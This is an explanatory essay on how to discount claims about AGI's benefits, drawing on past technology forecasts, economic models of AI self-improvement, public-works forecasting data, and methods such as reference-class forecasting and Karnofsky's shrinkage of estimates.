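In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Those ten years have now passed. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in radiology in 2025, and *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted his mistake about jobs. The claim that the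 world would need no new radiologists is scored "not delivered".

AI did become good at reading some scans, and patients have benefited. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk so that only the highest-risk ones needed two radiologists. The clinics found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading. Slightly fewer women developed cancer between screenings, but that difference could be due to chance, and the trial has not shown whether fewer will die. The part of Hinton's forecast about reading scans counts as "delivered late or in part". He overlooked that radiologists also do procedures and advise other doctors, and that hospitals order more scans when reading them gets cheaper.

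In 2013 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas announced that it would use IBM's Watson system in its "mission to eradicate cancer". It spent about $62 million on the project, then shelved it without using the system to treat patients, so this promise scores "not delivered".

Self-driving cars have a better record on safety than on meeting predicted dates. John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in *The Third Transportation Revolution* (2016) that private car ownership would "all but end" in major American cities by 2025. He expected streets and car parks to become homes, parks and wider pavements. Car ownership has hardly changed, so his forecast scores "not delivered".

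The cars do seem to be safer than human drivers. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel by Waymo, Google's sister company, with human driving in the same cities, and reported that Waymo's cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. The researchers work for Waymo and such crashes are rare, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the low end of their range is still a reduction of about 39 per cent. This is a real benefit to the people who would otherwise have been hurt, but it is still small nationally because Waymo operates in only some cities. About as many Americans died on the roads in 2025 as in the year before Zimmer made his forecast.

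## How much to discount a claim about the benefits of AGI

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years, which is about ten times the usual rate. The record of older promises is a reason to expect less, but it is hard to say how much less. Discounting a claimed benefit means reducing it based on how similar claims turned out, so it makes sense only if the older claims really are similar.

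### Whether the older technologies are a fair comparison

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI is a technology like electricity and the internet. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and institutions slowly adapt. Benefits come only near the end of this sequence, and each stage limits how quickly they arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the process to take decades, as it did when factories switched to electric motors.

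Some of their best evidence comes from fields where mistakes hurt people. They listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave or fare, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool did well in tests, partly by recognising cases doctors had already found, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.

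AI systems also learn more slowly when their mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, reached superhuman skill at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because developers couldn't let them crash freely. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra summarises the argument as two delays: developers have to wait for real-world data, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime.

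The argument against comparing AGI with earlier technologies is that none of them could do research. An electric motor could not work out a better factory layout, so engineers had to, and their work took up most of the time that electrification required. An AI system with the full range of human abilities could design the layout, write the training course, prepare the permit applications and even design its own successor. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) draws this contrast with cars, which changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets".

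Economists have worked out when such self-improvement would keep speeding up without any extra people or computers. In the basic model of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, it does so if

*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

Each letter is the percentage change that follows from a 1 per cent change in something else:

- *a* is the change in the pace of new improvements when existing algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI.
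- *b* is the change in AI's capabilities when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient.
- *c* is the change in the pace of new improvements when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable.

If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.8, for example, *c* must be above 0.875. In most industries *a* is well below 1, because the easy ideas are found first, so the outcome depends on how much AI helps. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of what models can do, would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain in September 2026 was about 9 per cent, and rising.

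Results from other models vary widely. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated AI taking over all software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth became unlimited within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops separately, and gives about a 50 per cent chance that better software could sustain the acceleration by itself, 65 per cent that better chip technology could, and 80 per cent that greater chip production could. Trammell and Korinek find that automating all production would raise growth dramatically, but that automating research alone might not. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds that a million AI researchers working at once may not get as far as a few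 working for much longer. After weighing nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, concluded that AI able to do most human work could plausibly make the economy grow ten times as fast, but that nobody should be highly confident that it will.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave a good reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025. Many of the limits on AI lie outside the machine, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. Researchers testing a heart drug have to wait to see which patients have heart attacks, however capable the model is. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the last century, although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious. But Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that AI was nowhere close to improving itself, which looks too confident a year later. They admitted in a footnote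 that their whole argument is more likely to be wrong if AI does improve itself.

The best answer to them is that progress can speed up even if individual steps, such as drug trials, cannot. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If AI picked drugs well enough that half succeeded, the same number of trials, each taking just as long, would produce five times as many treatments. Scott Alexander, who replied to the essay in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, considers self-improvement the main point in dispute. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* asks a more useful question, whether AGI can be developed in an "ivory tower" or only through repeated use in the real world.

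The older technologies seem a fair guide to what firms, schools and governments will do with a capability once it exists. They are a poorer guide to how fast AI's capabilities will grow, because none of them could take over the research itself, though some, such as computers and the internet, helped people develop their successors. A forecast about medicine depends on both how fast the capabilities grow and what institutions do with them.

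### Evidence that would favour either side

Thompson observed in May 2026 that, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, economic growth was average and unemployment was under 5 per cent. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it is weak evidence against the opposing view that a break from past trends will come only once AI can largely run its own research.

AI companies could answer part of the question by publishing more data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to report how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside their laboratories, how research spending is split between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. A productivity gain well above 15 per cent a point would mean self-improvement was probably under way. Even then, AI might become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else, which the economists call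 an acceleration in "narrow" capabilities.

Better measures of benefits are the share of drugs that succeed in trials, the time from first human trial to approval, and productivity in slow-moving industries such as construction and health care. If these improve sharply within a few years of a jump in AI's capabilities, the older technologies are a bad comparison. If they stay on trend for a decade while capabilities keep rising fast, Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

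### How planners correct forecasts for public works

Governments have a similar problem when they decide whether to build a railway, because the people who forecast its benefits often want it built. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) compares forecasts with results for 2,062 public projects in 104 countries. In the table below, 1 means the average forecast was exactly right.

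| Type of project | Projects with benefit data | Actual ÷ forecast benefit | Actual ÷ forecast cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus rapid transit | 4 | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| Rail | 74 | 0.66 | 1.40 |
| Tunnels | 23 | 0.81 | 1.36 |
| Dams | 84 | 0.89 | 1.96 |
| Power plants | 23 | 0.94 | 1.36 |
| Bridges | 26 | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| Roads | 532 | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| Buildings | 20 | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| All | 786 | 0.94 | 1.39 |

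Overall, benefits fell only 6 per cent short of forecasts, but two-thirds of the projects are roads, whose benefits planners forecast well. If each project type counts equally, the shortfall is 17 per cent. Flyvbjerg and Bester say forecast ratios of benefits to costs are typically 50 to 200 per cent too high. Their averages give a wider range, from about 29 per cent for roads (1.24 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 1.29) to 236 per cent for bus rapid transit, though the last figure is based on very few projects.

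"Benefit" here usually means use in the first year, such as the number of passengers on a new line, so these forecasts are closer to adoption forecasts than to effect forecasts. Most projects that fall short at first never catch up, so judging them on their first year is usually fair. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it carried 45 per cent of the train passengers that planners had forecast for its first year.

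Flyvbjerg's remedy is reference class forecasting, which Britain and Denmark have made mandatory for some public projects:

1. Find completed projects of the same type.
2. Divide the actual result by the forecast for each one.
3. Adjust the new forecast by the typical ratio, and use the spread of the ratios to show how uncertain it is.

If a railway's promoters expect 10 million passengers a year, the adjusted forecast would be 6.6 million. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work inspired the method, called this the "outside view" because the planner looks at how similar projects went before considering what is special about this one.

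Even honest forecasts can need correcting, because governments tend to build the projects that look best on paper, and those are more likely to have been overestimated. Muehlhauser describes this problem in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. Suppose several options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of three options will appear to be worth 0.85, and the best-looking of ten will appear to be worth 1.54. The public mostly hears the boldest of many AI forecasts, and these would tend to disappoint even if the forecasters as a group had no bias.

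Nobody can apply Flyvbjerg's method properly to AGI, because it needs a ratio for every past case and most promises about radio or the internet included no numbers. Three rougher methods are possible, each illustrated below with Amodei's claim of a tenfold speed-up.

### Turning the count into a probability

The simplest method starts from how often claims of the same kind came true. If *k* out of *n* did, the estimated chance for the next one is

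(*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised this rule in the eighteenth century. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so that three failures in a row don't imply that success is impossible. The figures below come from applying the rule to the pooled count of older claims, excluding those that nobody could score or whose conditions were never met.

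| Older claims | Number that succeeded | Estimated chance | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, at least in part | 26 of 54 | 48% | 35–61% |
| Material, at least in part | 13 of 20 | 64% | 43–82% |
| Material, in full | 2 of 20 | 14% | 3–30% |
| Political, at least in part | 2 of 13 | 20% | 5–43% |

A claim about medicine fits best with the material claims. Based on the record of those claims, there is a 64 per cent chance that AI will speed up medical progress at least somewhat, and a 14 per cent chance that it will do so about as much and as soon as Amodei says.

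The intervals are wide, but they still understate the uncertainty, because the rule treats the claims as independent draws from one pool when a few people made many of them. The health claims in the pool were about saving money rather than curing people. The rule also ignores everything particular to the new claim, so it gives a carefully argued claim the same probability as an unsupported one.

### Multiplying the steps

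A reader who knows something about the claim can split it into steps and estimate each one, assuming that all the earlier steps have succeeded:

chance of the benefit on time = chance the system works × chance people adopt it × chance it has the claimed effect × chance the effect comes on time

Amodei's forecast applies only if powerful AI exists, so the estimates take that for granted. They are illustrative guesses:

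- **It works (0.8).** AI makes biological discoveries about ten times as fast as people do now. Its results in mathematics make this plausible, but biology also needs laboratory experiments.
- **People adopt it (0.7).** Companies run the trials, regulators approve the treatments and health systems pay for them.
- **It has the claimed effect (0.5).** Patients' health eventually improves as much as it would have in 50 to 100 ordinary years.
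- **It comes on time (0.3).** All this happens within 10 years. Only 5 of the 26 older claims that came at least partly true did so in full, which suggests about 0.2, but some of the others fell short in size rather than timing.

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 0.08

Multiplying the probabilities gives 8 per cent, or 28 per cent without the deadline. Someone who expects AI to overcome most obstacles might choose 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, which gives 41 per cent. A sceptic might choose 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which gives about 2 per cent. Most of the gap comes from the last two numbers, the ones Narayanan and Kapoor's critics dispute.

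This method is easy to abuse. Ten steps that each have a 90 per cent chance of success have only a 35 per cent chance of all succeeding, so a critic can make any forecast look very unlikely by adding steps. People also tend to forget that the estimate for each step should assume the earlier steps succeeded. If AI had already produced hundreds of promising drugs, for example, regulators would be under great pressure to speed up testing, so the estimated chance of adoption should be higher.

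### Shrinking the claim towards the usual pace

Both methods so far estimate whether a claim will come true, but not what to expect if it doesn't. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), published by the charity evaluator GiveWell, its co-founder Karnofsky proposed a way to adjust the size of a claimed benefit.

Karnofsky used restaurant reviews to explain the adjustment. Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88. Karnofsky argued that estimates of how much good a charity does need the same treatment, and Dario Amodei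 worked out the mathematics for him. Under this method, the final figure is an average of the estimate and what one would have expected without it, with more weight on whichever is more certain.

For a claim about speed, it makes sense to take the average on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1 to 10 is as big a step as going from 10 to 100. If the usual pace of progress counts as 1, the formula is short:

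adjusted speed-up = (claimed speed-up)^weight

The next table applies it to a claimed tenfold speed-up lasting ten years. The last column assumes that cancer death rates fall by 2 per cent in each ordinary year of progress.

| Weight on the claim | Adjusted speed-up | Ordinary years of progress in a decade | Fall in cancer death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 13 | 22% |
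| 0.3 | 2 | 20 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 40 | 55% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 87% |

The weight depends on how reliable the claim is compared with how much progress normally varies:

weight = *V* ÷ (*V* + *E*)

*V* is the variance of actual speed-ups in past cases and *E* is the variance of the error in claims like this one, both on the logarithmic scale. If the pace of medicine typically varies by a factor of two and such claims are typically wrong by a factor of three, the weight is about 0.3. The weight should be higher for a claim that rests on trial results, several unrelated lines of evidence, or a forecaster's good record with similar questions, and lower for one that rests on analogy or a string of guesses. A weight of 0.3 seems reasonable for Amodei's claim, because he argues in detail about discoveries but has little evidence yet from patients. A reader should then expect medicine to advance about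 twice as fast as usual.

Bolder claims should usually get less weight. Karnofsky imagined someone whose actions are normally worth between −1 and 1, and who hears that a new action is worth *X*, with an error as large as *X*. On a linear scale, the adjusted value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01. A promise to end all disease therefore deserves less weight than a promise to halve deaths from one disease.

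Choosing the starting point is the hardest part. David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, took an estimate that a certain kind of charity could save a life for $100, and assumed that this was among the best 5 per cent of such charities. The typical cost per life would be about $4,500 if costs at most of the charities varied by a factor of up to 10,000, but only $260 if they varied by a factor of up to ten. Karnofsky thought that reference classes were too debatable for exact formulas in most cases, and preferred to state an intuition openly. But intuition is also subject to the optimizer's curse because, as Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out, someone who compares options informally is still picking the one that looks best from uncertain estimates.

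The philosopher Toby Ord agreed with Karnofsky about adjusting estimates but objected that the bell-shaped curves in the formula don't suit every case. This matters for AGI. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that self-improvement works and medicine really does advance ten times as fast, and a 90 per cent chance that it advances one and a half times as fast:

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.35

The average is close to the twofold speed-up given by a weight of 0.3, but no one in this example should expect to see a twofold speed-up. A health ministry would do better to plan for modest progress and prepare for a small chance of an enormous change.

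### Subtracting the harms

All three methods concern the benefit alone. The harms need their own estimate, which the reader then subtracts:

expected net benefit = adjusted benefit − (chance of the harm × size of the harm)

About 600,000 Americans die of cancer each year. If the death rate fell by about 4 per cent a year instead of 2, roughly 540,000 fewer people would die over ten years, ignoring changes in the population. If there were also a 1 per cent chance over the same period that someone would use biological information from AI to start an epidemic that killed 10 million Americans, the expected loss would be 100,000 lives, leaving a net gain of 440,000. At a 5.4 per cent chance, the expected loss would equal the gain. Nobody knows the true chance, and the example leaves out other diseases, other countries and harms that don't kill, such as lost jobs. Those non-fatal harms are better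 listed beside the total than included in it.

The risk of misuse is better counted separately than as a lower weight on the medical claim, because the drugs would work just as well whether or not someone misused the same knowledge. Counting it separately also makes it easier to see what could reduce it. Better controls on the sale of dangerous DNA sequences, for example, would lower the risk without delaying any cancer drugs.

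Forecasts of harm need the same scrutiny as forecasts of benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in AI as Normal Technology that many people had expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened by September 2025, but that nearly everyone was surprised by chatbots that encouraged users' delusions. Someone who discounts the tenfold speed-up to twofold but accepts the first alarming estimate of an epidemic will get a biased result.

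The record of forecasts about harms is harder to interpret, however. A warning can prevent the harm it describes and then look like a false alarm. A decade without a disaster also doesn't refute someone who put the chance of one at 1 per cent. These are reasons to discount a well-argued warning somewhat less than the apparent record of past warnings would suggest.

### Why one discount does not fit every claim

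Different promises about AGI need different discounts. Cutting them all by half would be simpler, but in the public works data, halving would improve forecasts for bus rapid transit and make those for roads, which were nearly right to begin with, much worse. Similarly, a promise of better hurricane warnings, based on a model that forecasters already use, needs a much smaller discount than a promise that AI will bring peace. Karnofsky made the same objection to people who multiplied hopeful estimates by 10 or 20 per cent to be safe, because such a figure has no connection to how weak the estimate is or how far it lies from past experience.

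A discount for claims about a technology's social effects also doesn't carry over to claims about its capabilities. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, forecast what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most things, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" and report that he conceded his predictions about its effects on society were mostly in the wrong direction. By Todd's scores, most people had also underestimated AI's abilities. Anyone who had discounted forecasts of AI's mathematical ability because television did not transform schools would have been badly wrong by the autumn of 2026. In the medical example, most of the discount should therefore apply to the steps between a discovery and a patient's recovery.
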